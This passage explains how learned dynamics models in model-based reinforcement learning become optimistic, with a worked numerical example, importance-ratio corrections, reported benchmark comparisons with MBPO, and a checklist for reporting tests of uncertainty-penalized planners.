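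This training produces an optimistic model by design. Suppose an action earns 9 or 1 with equal probability, for a true average of 5. In this one-step case, the best model under the shared objective weights each outcome by its reward, so it predicts 9 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The imagined return is then 8.2, and the gap is 3.2. But the shared objective equals log 5, so exponentiating it gives the true average. A tester who compared only the imagined return with the real return might conclude that training had failed.

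Wei and colleagues describe a related correction that multiplies each imagined return by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the model. In this example it gives 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 9 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) × 1 = 5. Over a long episode the ratios multiply, which can make the estimate very noisy.

In a small grid world where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the learned model made it slip towards the goal, and the policy learned faster than one trained with the true dynamics. On larger robot tasks, the extra term discouraged exploration, so they removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. This version loses the guarantee, but it performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on four tasks with a robot hand. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were steadier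 and more accurate than MBPO's, which became very large.

Training models for decisions could eventually make separate penalties simpler or unnecessary, as Wei and colleagues suggest. Value-equivalent models are another attempt at this.

### What to report

A test of any of these methods should make clear whether the forecast, the choice or the model has changed.

- **For the chosen plan or policy**, give the real return, the ordinary imagined return and the penalized score, along with λ and the way the uncertainty was estimated. If the method uses a halt rule, run the same policy in the model without the rule.
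- **For comparison**, give the same figures for the plan that the optimizer chooses with λ = 0. This shows whether caution raised the real return.
- **If the method retrains the model**, score one fixed set of plans with the old and new models, and compare both with the real returns. A smaller gap on the same plans means that the predictions for them have improved.
- **To measure the cost of caution**, execute some of the plans that scored well before the penalty but not after it. On a robot, this may be possible only in a simulator.

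If a planner's terminal value comes from a function trained on penalized rewards, removing the penalty from the planned steps alone leaves some of it in the forecast, because the value function already includes future penalties. A tester can train separate value functions for rewards and penalties, as *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* does, and use only the reward value function to compute the ordinary imagined return.
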